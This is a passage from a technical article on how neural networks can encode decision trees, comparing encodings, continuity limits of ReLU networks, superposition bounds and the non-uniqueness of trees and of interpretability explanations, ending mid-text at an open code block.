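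Merging every path like this collapses the d layers into a single layer with one ReLU per leaf. Each unit's total is 1 minus the number of wrong answers on its path. These units are the leaf units of the two-layer encoding, except that their bias is 0.5 higher and they use ReLUs instead of thresholds. With yes/no inputs, the two encodings therefore compute the same ANDs, but the two-layer encoding computes each leaf's AND in full, while the d-layer encoding builds it up in steps that several leaves share.

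### Size

In the layer-by-layer encoding, each new path indicator needs two weights, or one if its parent is the root, and each copy needs one. The total number of weights into the hidden layers is d·L + 2L − 4. For the example tree this is 16, compared with nine weights into the leaf units of the two-layer encoding.

The following table compares two trees with 1,024 leaves, a balanced one of depth 10 and a chain-shaped one of depth 1,023. It omits the output weights and the layer of 1,023 threshold units that both encodings need when the inputs are real numbers. The last two rows are for a network with skip connections, in which any layer can take the test answers as input and the output layer can take input from any leaf, so nothing needs copying.

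| Encoding | Tree | Hidden layers | Widest layer | Units | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | balanced | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Two-layer | chain | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 524,799 |
| Layer-by-layer | balanced | 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 12,284 |
| Layer-by-layer | chain | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 1,049,596 |
| Layer-by-layer with skip connections | balanced | 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 4,090 |
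| Layer-by-layer with skip connections | chain | 1,023 | 2 | 2,046 | 4,090 |

In a plain feedforward network, the layer-by-layer encoding is larger than the two-layer encoding for both trees, and no narrower. It has ten times as many units but only 20% more weights for the balanced tree, and about twice as many weights for the chain. Nearly all of the extra units and weights are there to copy values from one layer to the next. With skip connections, the number of weights in the layer-by-layer encoding depends only on the number of leaves, and for the chain it is less than 1% of the number in the two-layer encoding.

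Repeated variables also favor the layer-by-layer encoding. Suppose the balanced tree tests only 20 different yes/no variables. Each layer then has to carry at most 20 variables, so the plain network needs at most 2,226 units and 4,270 weights. A single layer of leaf units still needs 10,240 weights, because each of the 1,024 units has one weight for each of its ten literals.

### Every path is linearly readable

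Boix-Adserà's extraction algorithm requires every path indicator of a tree to be linearly readable, including the indicators for paths that stop partway down. Both encodings meet this condition.

In the two-layer encoding, most internal nodes have no neuron for their path indicator. But each node's indicator is the sum of the indicators of the leaves below it, and every leaf has a neuron. In the example tree:

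```
x1 > 5               = B + C + D
x1 > 5 and x2 > 2    = C + D
root (always 1)      = A + B + C + D
```

For the input (9, 1), only B is 1, so the three sums are 1, 0 and 1, as they should be. The test unit h1 also equals the first indicator, but no single neuron equals the second.

The weight vector for a node has a 1 for each leaf below it and a 0 everywhere else. Its length is the square root of the number of those leaves, which is √3 for "x1 > 5" and at most √L for any node. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, no node's weight vector is longer than 32.

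The length also depends on the scale of the activations. In the network of Natarajan and colleagues, the correct leaf unit outputs a small number ε instead of 1, so every weight has to be 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, the vector for "x1 > 5" would have length 1,732 even though the tree and its paths are the same.

In the full layer-by-layer encoding, each path indicator below the root is a single neuron, so its readout vector has length 1. The root's indicator is the sum of its two children's indicators, so its readout vector has length √2. The last hidden layer also contains every leaf, so the sums from the two-layer encoding work on that layer alone.

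In the version that computes only "yes" children, a path that ends with a "yes" still has its own neuron. If a path ends with one or more "no" answers, its indicator is the unit for the last "yes" child on the path, minus the unit for the "yes" child at each later split. Leaf C, for example, is y2 − y3. If the path has no "yes" answers, the sum starts with the constant 1. For a path of length k, the sum has at most k + 1 terms, each with weight 1 or −1. Counting the constant as a weight, the weight vector's length is at most √(k + 1), which is at most √(d + 1) for any path in the tree.

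That bound can be large. In a 1,024-leaf chain that continues along its "no" branches, the deepest leaf needs all 1,024 terms, for a length of 32. It is better to compute whichever child has more leaves below it and find the other by subtraction. Each move to a child found by subtraction then at least halves the remaining leaves, so no path has more than log₂ L such moves. The length is at most √(1 + log₂ L), or about 3.3 for 1,024 leaves, and in the chain it never exceeds √2.

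The next layer can use an indicator that has no neuron of its own, because a ReLU neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum can include the subtraction. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that if weighted sums equal two features to within a small error, another layer can compute their AND, also with a small error. They also prove that this can fail for features that can only be separated with a cutoff, since two such features can have an AND that stays inseparable whatever ReLU layer comes next.

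Small errors can still build up over many levels. If every literal is off by 0.05, the indicator of a path with ten tests can be off by 0.5. The correct leaf could then output 0.5 on one input, and a wrong leaf could output 0.5 on another. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate the layers that compute ANDs with layers that push the values back toward 0 and 1.

### Readable paths without a tree

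A tree's paths can all be linearly readable in a network that wasn't built from that tree. For example, a depth-2 tree that tests a at the root and b on both sides has the same four leaf indicators as a tree that tests b first and a second. The literal b is the sum of two of them, "a and b" and "not a, and b". All of the second tree's paths are therefore linearly readable in the first tree's two-layer encoding, so readability alone cannot show which test comes first.

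A network can also make many ANDs readable without any tree. In one construction by Hänni and colleagues, each ReLU is connected to a random subset of the yes/no inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is on only when at least two inputs in its subset are 1. The average of all the units connected to two given inputs approximates the AND of those inputs. For a fixed error, the number of units needed grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights almost always makes every pairwise AND readable.

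Both results assume that only a few inputs are 1 at a time. A tree's tests often don't meet this condition, since about half the answers are yes when the yes/no inputs are random. The savings also appear only at very large sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the number of units in the first construction as proportional to (log m)⁸/ε² for m inputs and error ε, and notes that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With an error of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion units, while using one unit for each pair of inputs takes only 0.5 trillion.

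## Continuous inputs and the limits of ReLU networks

The AND units of the last two sections work only with answers that are exactly 0 or 1. A threshold unit can produce such answers from real-valued inputs, but a ReLU can't, because its output is a continuous function of its input. Sums and compositions of ReLUs are also continuous, so the same is true of a ReLU network of any depth.

When x2 = 9, the example tree's output jumps from 10 to 30 as x1 passes 5. A continuous function has nearly the same value just below and just above x1 = 5, so its largest error near there must be at least 10, half the jump. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can match the tree exactly only on inputs some distance from the thresholds.

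### Ramps in place of thresholds

Two ReLUs can imitate a threshold t with a ramp of width w:

```
ramp(x) = ReLU((x − t)/w) − ReLU((x − t)/w − 1)
```

The ramp is 0 up to t, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 from t + w onward. With w = 0.1, the example tree becomes:

```
a = ReLU(10·x1 − 50) − ReLU(10·x1 − 51)
b = ReLU(10·x2 − 20) − ReLU(10·x2 − 21)
c = ReLU(10·x1 − 80) − ReLU(10·x1 − 81)

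A = ReLU(1 − a)            B = ReLU(a − b)
C = ReLU(a + b − c − 1)    D = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

output = 10A + 20B + 30C + 40D
```

The subtractions do not require separate units, because each leaf unit can include them in its weighted sum. The network therefore has six ReLUs in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The input (9, 1) is not on any of the slopes, so a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 exactly, and the output is 20.

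Errors occur only where a ramp is partway up and its test matters. If x1 is at most 5, then a = 0, which keeps B, C and D at 0 whatever b is, so a half-finished answer to x2 > 2 does no harm there. For inputs spread uniformly over the square from 0 to 10 in both coordinates, the areas are:

| Strip | Where it matters | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| x1 between 5 and 5.1 | everywhere | 1% |
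| x2 between 2 and 2.1 | x1 above 5 | 0.5% |
| x1 between 8 and 8.1 | x2 above 2 | 0.8% |

The network is wrong on about 2.3% of the square (2.28% if we count the two small squares where strips overlap only once).

The errors can be large, and they depend on how the network computes its ANDs. The next table compares the network above with the version from the previous section that computes only the "yes" children:

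| Input | a | b | c | Tree | Leaf units | "Yes" children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.05, 9) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| (5.05, 2.05) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| (8.05, 2.05) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 25 |

In the first row, both networks output 20, leaf B's value, although leaf B's region ends at x2 = 2. They do so only because the output passes through 20 on its way from 10 to 30. In the second row, the leaf units add up to 0.5 instead of 1, and the output of 5 is below every value in the tree. The "yes"-only version avoids this because its four leaf indicators are never negative and always add up to 1, which makes its output a weighted average of leaf values.

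A ramp also has to be narrower than the leaves it separates. If a leaf covers only the inputs from 8 to 8.05, a ramp of width 0.1 is only halfway up when the next ramp starts, so the leaf's unit never outputs more than 0.5.

### The price of a narrow ramp

Making the ramps ten times narrower cuts the wrong area to about 0.23% of the square, but the first-layer weights grow from 10 to 100. In general, they grow as 1/w. Other arrangements can distribute this growth among the weights but can't avoid it. To rise from 10 to 30 within a distance of 0.1, the output needs a slope of at least 200 somewhere. A network's slope is found by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output and adding the products. Ten layers with weights of 2 give a factor of 1,024, so a deep network can have steep ramps without any large weights.

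The same trade-off holds for a much wider class of functions. *Shallow ReLU neural networks and finite elements* (Jin, 2024) covers functions that are constant or linear on each of a set of convex cells. For any ε > 0, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any such function exactly at all points at least ε from the edges of the cells. Jin's formula gives 10 units in the first layer and 5 in the second for the example tree on the square.

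Jin's construction uses distances to the sides of a cell instead of ramps. Leaf C's cell runs from 5 to 8 in x1 and from 2 to 10 in x2, so anywhere inside it the distances to the four sides add up to 3 + 8 = 11. Outside the cell, at least one of these distances is negative and a ReLU turns it into 0, so the total exceeds 11. A second-layer unit can subtract a large multiple of this excess so that the unit is off outside the cell. To leave room for the unit to switch off, Jin measures the distances from sides moved inward by ε. The excess just outside the cell can then be as small as ε, so the multiple has to grow as 1/ε.

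As ε shrinks, the average error over the square goes to zero. The largest error doesn't, because of the jump.

Computers, however, can represent only some of the real numbers. Just above 5, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. If the ramp were that narrow, with a weight of about two million, no representable input near 5 would land on the slope, and exact arithmetic would reproduce the test perfectly. But computers also round intermediate results. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, give the example (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which should equal 1. For a small enough δ, the computer rounds 1 + δ to 1 and returns 0. A steep ramp can fail in the same way because it also multiplies a small difference by a large number. Park and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can still fit any finite set of input–output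 pairs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, under a mild condition on the inputs.

### Sigmoid and tanh versions

Many tree-to-network conversions use smooth S-shaped functions instead of ramps. Biau and colleagues replace the ±1 threshold with tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold, and use separate values of γ for the tests and the leaves. In *Mapping Auto-context Decision Forests to Deep ConvNets for Semantic Segmentation* (2015), Richmond, Kainmueller and colleagues use tanh for the tests and a sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, for the leaves. They multiply each test's weight and bias by a large constant to imitate a hard split. During training the constant can be smaller, because very steep units have gradients close to zero almost everywhere.

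The width of the transition is again inversely proportional to the weight. With γ = 40, tanh(γu) is 0.964 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.9993 at 0.1. Tanh never quite reaches 1, so the network is slightly wrong everywhere, whereas with a ramp it is exactly right outside a strip.

### The cost of a tree with one hidden layer

All the networks above have two hidden layers. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, used a measure called Radon total variation to study how complex a network with only one hidden layer must be to represent a tree.

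The total weight of a network with one hidden layer is the sum, over its hidden units, of the absolute value of the unit's output weight times the length of its input weight vector. Biases are not counted. A function's Radon total variation, or norm for short, is the smallest total weight with which a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of unlimited width can represent it. Approaching the function in the limit counts as representing it, and the network may add a linear function of the input without increasing its total weight.

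The idea comes from *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019), which showed that penalizing the squared weights of a very wide network during training amounts to penalizing this norm. For a function of one input, the norm is essentially the total amount by which the slope changes. A ramp's slope rises by 1/w and later falls by 1/w, so its norm is 2/w, or 20 for a width of 0.1.

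A hard tree has an infinite norm because its output jumps. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* that any function with a finite norm has a bounded slope, which rules out jumps. Kumar gives a longer proof of the same result for trees.

Ramps remove the jumps, which is enough to make the norm finite when there is one input. With two or more inputs, the norm of a ramp-smoothed tree is generally still infinite, for much the same reason that one layer of threshold units can't represent the tree. Each ReLU changes slope along an entire straight line, but in the ramp version of the example tree, the slope changes along x2 = 2 only where x1 is above 5.

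Unlimited width doesn't help, as long as the total weight is finite. The change in slope at a point on the line x2 = 2 comes from the units whose lines pass through that point. Units whose line is x2 = 2 contribute the same change at every point, and any other unit's line crosses x2 = 2 at most once. A finite total weight can give a non-zero share to these crossing units at only countably many points, and a line segment has uncountably many. The network's change in slope therefore has to be the same at almost every point of the line, but in the ramp-smoothed tree it is zero on one side of x1 = 5 and non-zero on the other.

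*Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (McCarty, 2023) proves the general theorem, which Ongie and colleagues had conjectured. If a continuous function has finitely many linear pieces and a finite norm, some one-hidden-layer network of finite width computes it exactly. The theorem applies to ramps combined by ReLU ANDs. Kumar multiplies the ramps instead, so the function is curved where two of them overlap, and the result Kumar cites for piecewise linear functions doesn't strictly cover it. The argument about lines does cover the function, at least with two inputs, because it doesn't require linear pieces.

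Kumar also proves that the norm is infinite for a product of two or more sigmoids with perpendicular splits. This result concerns the whole of space, and the infinity comes from the function's behavior over very long distances. For data from a bounded region, we can multiply the function by another smooth one that is 1 on the region and fades to 0 outside it. Ongie and colleagues proved that sufficiently smooth functions have a finite norm if they and enough of their derivatives are integrable, and the product meets that condition. A sigmoid-smoothed tree therefore has a finite norm on a bounded region, although the norm is still large if the tree is steep. The ramp result still holds on a bounded region, because the slope changes stop inside the square.

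Gaussian smoothing blurs the whole hard tree at once instead of softening each split, and it gives a finite norm even over all of space. Kumar's upper bound on this norm contains the factor (3.8/σ)^d, where σ is the width of the blur and d is the number of inputs. With σ = 0.1, each extra input multiplies that factor by 38. This is only an upper bound, so the true norm might grow more slowly.

With a second hidden layer, a ramp-smoothed tree no longer requires an infinite norm. The network at the start of this section computes the ramp version of the example tree exactly, and its largest weight into a hidden unit is 10. Ongie and colleagues give a similar example, a pyramid-shaped function that has an infinite norm with one hidden layer but that a small network with two can compute exactly. Adding a second layer does not produce a hard tree's jumps, however. To approximate them more and more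 closely, a network needs steeper and steeper slopes, which it can get through larger weights, more units or more layers.

### Correct decisions from a different score

The results change completely if the network only has to make the right decisions. Most classifiers compute a score and then apply a cutoff, and the cutoff can supply the jump that the network can't. Take the question of whether an input belongs to leaf C, where x1 is between 5 and 8 and x2 is above 2. One hidden layer with three ReLUs is enough:

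```
score = −ReLU(5 − x1) − ReLU(x1 − 8) − ReLU(2 − x2)
```

The score is 0 throughout leaf C's region and negative outside it, so the rule "score at least 0" gives the right answer for every input not exactly on a threshold. The score is 0 at (6, 4) and −2 at (9, 1). The total weight is 3.

However, the score keeps falling as the input moves away from the region, whereas leaf C's indicator is 0 everywhere outside it. DTSemNet, which picks the leaf with the highest score, also makes a whole tree's decisions with a single hidden layer of ReLUs.

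A network can therefore agree with a tree on every decision without having a tree-shaped score, because agreement only shows which side of the cutoff each score falls on. A tree's raw output is flat inside each leaf and changes abruptly between leaves, so checking whether a network's score is tree-like requires looking at its output before the cutoff is applied. For a regression tree, such as the example with values from 10 to 40, the raw output is the prediction, so there are no cutoff decisions to match.

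Kumar constructs a score between 0 and 1 that can come close to the indicator. For a box in any number of dimensions d, the score is exactly 1 inside and falls smoothly toward 0 outside, at a rate set by λ. A cutoff at 1 recovers the box exactly, and the norm is finite. If the inputs are spread uniformly, the average difference between the score and the indicator shrinks as 1/λ, but Kumar's bound on the norm grows as λ^d. The score is also barely below 1 just outside the box, so with this cutoff, a finite network that approximates the score could put the boundary in the wrong place.

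### Kumar's experiment

Kumar also trained networks to recognize a five-dimensional box. Each input was uniform between 0 and 1, and the label was 1 if all five were between about 0.047 and 0.953, which is true for about 61% of points. There were 100,000 training points, 20,000 of them held out for validation, and another 20,000 points for testing. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLUs and were trained to minimize the squared error of their raw output. Kumar measured how well the predicted region overlapped with the true box, once with a fixed cutoff of 0 and once with whichever of 201 cutoffs worked best on the validation data.

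As a stand-in for the norm, Kumar used half the sum of the squared weights, without the biases:

| Hidden units | Norm proxy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 24.1 |
| 16 | 39.6 |
| 32 | 119.7 |
| 64 | 189.2 |
| 128 | 264.2 |
| 256 | 374.8 |

Kumar reports that a better cutoff can substantially improve the overlap without changing the network. This illustrates the difference between scores and decisions, but the fixed cutoff of 0 was a poor starting point. The natural cutoff for a network trained with squared error on labels of 0 and 1 is near 0.5, so a cutoff of 0 accepts many inputs whose scores suggest they are probably outside the box.

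Kumar takes the rising proxy to mean that a better fit requires a larger norm. The numbers are weak evidence for that, because the proxy is only an upper bound on the norm of the function the network computes. Redundant units can raise the proxy without changing the function, and wider networks can contain more of them.

A second experiment, with ten inputs and widths from 8 to 512, supports the same conclusion. Kumar recorded the proxy when each network first reached a given test error, and it still grew with width. The target errors were 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The last three were very easy to reach, because about half the labels were 1 and a network that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

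## Many networks for one tree, and many trees for one function

Adding redundant units is one way to change a network without changing the function it computes. Different trees can also compute the same function, so a tree found in a trained network may be only one of several that fit the network equally well.

### Reordering, rescaling and deeper rewrites

The simplest change is to reorder the neurons in a layer and move their weights with them. The two-layer encoding of the example tree has three test units and four leaf units, so 3! × 4! = 144 networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

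ReLUs also allow rescaling, because ReLU(λv) = λ·ReLU(v) for any positive λ. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ, provided we divide its outgoing weights by λ. In the layer-by-layer network that computes only the "yes" children, the unit y2 is the path indicator for "x1 > 5 and x2 > 2". With λ = 5, the network becomes:

```
y1 = ReLU(a)
z2 = ReLU(5·y1 + 5b − 5)        (equal to 5·y2)
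y3 = ReLU(0.2·z2 + c − 1)

output = 10 + 10·y1 + 2·z2 + 10·y3
```

For x1 = 9 and x2 = 4, all three answers are yes, so y1 = 1, z2 = 5 and y3 = 1. The output is 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40, as before. A linear readout can still recover the path indicator, but with a weight of 0.2 instead of 1.

Threshold units allow even more freedom. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number without having to change its outgoing weights. We can also change the bias alone. For example, leaf B's unit in the two-layer encoding works with any bias greater than −1 and at most 0.

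Reordering and rescaling never change the number of hidden layers, so they cannot account for all the ReLU networks that compute one function. For example, the ramp that stands in for the test x1 > 5 has a version with one layer of ReLUs and a version with two:

```
ReLU(10·x1 − 50) − ReLU(10·x1 − 51)  =  ReLU(1 − ReLU(51 − 10·x1))
```

At x1 = 5.05, both sides equal 0.5. Zhang and Bölcskei use the same identity, without the rescaled input, to show that changes within single layers are not enough. They then characterize all the changes that preserve a ReLU network's function.

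Their method translates each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, using an extraction algorithm from *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The logic has a short list of axioms, such as "x AND y = y AND x". Zhang and Bölcskei prove that two networks compute the same function if and only if applying the axioms a finite number of times turns one network's formula into the other's. That axiom corresponds to reordering neurons. The associative law, used earlier to merge nested ANDs into one, corresponds to a change across several layers. Another axiom, "x AND not x = 0", allows us to remove a branch that no input can reach.

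The basic theorem covers networks that have integer weights and biases and whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. With extra axioms for scaling, it extends to arbitrary real weights and to any closed, bounded box of inputs. The networks must also meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. The theorem does not cover hard-threshold networks, because their outputs are discontinuous. It guarantees only that a derivation exists, and the derivation may be very long. Even checking whether two ordinary Boolean formulas always agree is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

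The changes also differ in how they affect the three senses in which a network can contain a tree. Reordering and rescaling keep every readable feature readable. A deeper rewrite can replace the hidden units altogether, which can make a feature unreadable. The counting network, for example, has the right output for every input, but leaf C is not readable from it.

### The same function with another question first

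The example tree asks about x1 first. The following tree asks about x2 first and gives the same output for every input:

```
x2 > 2 ?
├─ no  → x1 > 5 ?
│        ├─ no  → 10
│        └─ yes → 20
└─ yes → x1 > 5 ?
         ├─ no  → 10
         └─ yes → x1 > 8 ?
                  ├─ no  → 30
                  └─ yes → 40
```

This tree has five leaves instead of four, because the new root cuts leaf A's region in two and each half needs its own leaf with the value 10. The input (9, 1) now takes the path "x2 ≤ 2, then x1 > 5", but it still gets the output 20.

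Six trees compute this function with these three tests, not counting trees with a test we could delete without changing the output. Each test is the root of two of them. One tree has four leaves, four trees have five, and one tree has six. The original is the only one with four leaves, because a root test on x2 > 2 would split leaf A's region and a root test on x1 > 8 would split leaf B's.

The smallest tree is not always unique. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "x1 AND x2", which has two equally small trees, one for each order of the tests. It calls trees that give the same output for every input "predictively equivalent". Such trees can still behave differently in use. If x2 is missing and x1 is 3, the original example tree returns 10, while the tree above cannot get past its root. Some common measures of a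 variable's importance also depend on where in the tree its test appears.

McTavish and colleagues measured how common this is among trees fitted to real data. For each dataset, they listed all the trees whose score was within a set margin of the best, where the score combines the error rate with a penalty for each leaf. They then counted how many different functions those trees compute:

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial redundancies | Different functions |
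|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (acceptance of coupons) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On each dataset, at most about a fifth of the trees compute distinct functions. After trivial redundancies are removed, 40% to 61% of the remaining trees are still duplicates.

To recognize duplicates, McTavish and colleagues rewrite each tree as a minimal OR of ANDs, which doesn't record the order of the questions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that this rewriting can take exponential time. They also point out that the comparison can report two equivalent trees as different unless the software makes the same choices on every run. They give methods that take polynomial time.

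Two trees are much easier to compare than two networks, because a simple polynomial-time check can tell whether they are equivalent. The check compares every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other. If some input could reach both leaves, their values must match. The original example tree and the one above have 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of leaves. Only five of these pairs can share an input, and the values agree in all five, so the trees are equivalent.

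### Symmetries of trained soft trees

Do separate training runs produce different trees, or the same trees written differently? Kanoh and Sugiyama (2024), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Differentiable Tree Ensembles*, studied this for soft trees, which use sigmoids in place of hard tests so that gradient descent can train them. They considered three changes that leave the output of a group of trees unchanged:

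- Changing the order of the trees.
- Reversing a test and swapping the two subtrees below it, as when "x1 > 5" becomes "x1 ≤ 5". The example tree has three tests, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to write it.
- Swapping the tests at two depths and rearranging the leaves to match. This works only in oblivious trees, where all nodes at the same depth share one test.

A complete tree of depth D has 2^D − 1 tests, so it has 2^(2^D − 1) equivalent forms under reversals alone, or 128 for depth 3. An oblivious tree has D tests, which can also be reordered, so it has 2^D·D! forms, or 48 for depth 3. None of these changes turns the example tree into the one with x2 > 2 at the root, because they all preserve the number of leaves.

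Kanoh and Sugiyama trained pairs of models from different random starting points on 16 datasets and averaged the weights of each pair in varying proportions. If the two models represent the same function in different ways, the averaged models should remain accurate once the trees are aligned. With 256 ordinary trees of depth 2, the largest loss in test accuracy was 6.8 percentage points on average without alignment. Matching up the trees reduced this to 0.8 points, and also allowing reversed tests reduced it to 0.5. For oblivious trees of the same depth, the three figures were 7.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

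Much of the apparent difference between two runs therefore came from how the trees were written. But this doesn't show that the runs found the same trees, because an average of 256 small trees can be accurate even if many individual matches are poor. The loss also grew with depth.

### Path indicators without neurons of their own

A network can also represent a tree's path indicators without giving any of them its own neuron. In superposition, a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions, each as a direction in that space. The directions overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from other active features.

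Leaf indicators are well suited to this kind of storage because only one is on at a time. Suppose each of 1,024 leaves has a direction in 444 dimensions, with coordinates of equal size and random signs. A standard probability bound shows that some choice of signs keeps the overlap between any two directions between −0.25 and 0.25. Reading along a leaf's own direction then gives 1 when the leaf is on and a number in that range when it is off.

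Nodes higher up are harder to read. In the two-layer encoding, we could read a node by adding up the leaves below it. Here, doing that for a node with 512 leaves below it also adds up 512 small errors, which typically total about √(512/444) ≈ 1.07. That is larger than the difference between on and off, so the readout is useless even though each leaf is readable on its own.

The network also has to compute the indicators before it can store them. The random-subset construction by Hänni and colleagues makes the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs readable to within an error ε, and gives each input its own coordinate. If the inputs already overlap, their theorem requires about √m/ε² neurons, times powers of log m. For deep circuits with m gates per layer, their construction needs a width of about m^(2/3), because the network has to keep correcting its errors. Here too, only a few inputs can be on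 at once.

A leaf at depth n is an AND of n literals, not two. For ANDs of n inputs, Hänni and colleagues state a width of about n/ε², again times powers of log m. However, with d neurons, the construction in their proof sketch has an error of roughly (log m)²/d^(1/n). For n = 10, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many neurons, so the construction is a poor way to compute a tree's deep leaves in one step.

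*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on such savings. If a network can compute any list of m′ ANDs with the right choice of weights, the weights have to specify the list, which takes about m′·log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least about √(m′·log m′), even if the network may make some errors. The paper also gives a construction that uses about √m′·log m′ neurons and makes no errors, for inputs with at most a fixed number of features on. For a million ANDs, the two formulas give about 4,500 and 20,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

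The constructions that compute all pairs can use fewer neurons because the list of pairs is fixed in advance. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the greater capacity of Adler and Shavit's deep networks to their use of a threshold after each stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues keep approximate values.

Thresholds also help with reading. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a vector needs if it stores m features in random directions, with k of them on, and a separate threshold unit reads each pairwise AND. When k is small compared with m, the vector needs about 8k·log m dimensions for all the ANDs to be correct with high probability, and about 16k·log m for the average number of errors to approach zero. The average is harder to control because one unlucky input can produce many errors at once. A better cutoff reduces these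 requirements to 2k·log m and 4k·log m.

For a million features with ten of them on, the more exact versions of these formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, although they hold precisely only in the limit of large k. This count excludes the threshold units, one for each of the 500 billion pairs. These ANDs also need a cutoff, so they are not linearly readable in the sense used for tree paths.

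| Result | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, all pairs, separate inputs | (log m)⁸/ε² neurons | each AND within ε |
| Hänni and colleagues, all pairs, overlapping inputs | √m/ε² neurons, times powers of log m | each AND within ε |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound for any m′ pairs | √(m′·log m′) neurons | applies even if some errors are allowed |
| Adler and Shavit, construction for any m′ pairs | √m′·log m′ neurons | none |
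| Li and colleagues, reading all pairs with cutoffs | 2 to 16 times k·log m dimensions | none with high probability, or an average approaching zero |

Training can find a solution of this general kind, though not the one in the proofs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 ReLUs to make all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs linearly readable, with exactly three inputs on at a time. Each neuron's incoming weights took only two values, typically in a ratio like 0.1 to −0.25, in a seemingly random pattern. For any two inputs, this sorts the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other inputs, their outputs are:

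| Weights on the two inputs | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q: 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| R: −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S: −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined: 4(P + S − Q − R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. No neuron computes it alone, and every neuron contributes to every AND. Newgas found that training distributed the computation this way even when the layer had enough neurons to give each AND its own. When ten or more inputs were on, training began to favor cruder solutions, such as 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

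### Counting explanations of small trained networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, provide the most direct evidence that explanations of trained networks are not unique. They trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example computes XOR perfectly and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

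They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, consistent with the gates of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, such as a particular combination of ANDs and ORs, and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate results. They tested each match by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

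These totals include different kinds of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits counted separately may differ by only one connection. More tellingly, two different algorithms passed a test based on interventions in the same network.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

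Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from large language models. Their results show that current tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but do not show how many explanations a large network would have.

### What the function fixes and what the network fixes

For the example tree, we can say exactly which properties have a unique answer:

| Property of the tree | Fixed by |
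|---|---|
| Output values and the region where each one applies | the function |
| Thresholds where the output changes | the function |
| Smallest possible number of leaves | the function |
| Which path indicators are linearly readable, and with what size of weights | the network |
| Which nodes have their own neurons | the network |
| Which answer to a test counts as "yes" | neither |
| Order of the tests | neither, in general |

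Any tree that matches this function's raw output on the whole input space must include the tests x1 > 5, x2 > 2 and x1 > 8, because the output jumps at each of these boundaries. If the tree only has to match the function on a finite dataset, the thresholds can move between data points.

The order of the tests is harder to pin down, even with full access to the network. Readable paths did not reveal it for the depth-2 trees that test a and b, and they don't for the example tree either. In its two-layer encoding, where h2 is the unit for x2 > 2, the two leaves with value 10 in the tree that starts with x2 > 2 are also linearly readable:

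```
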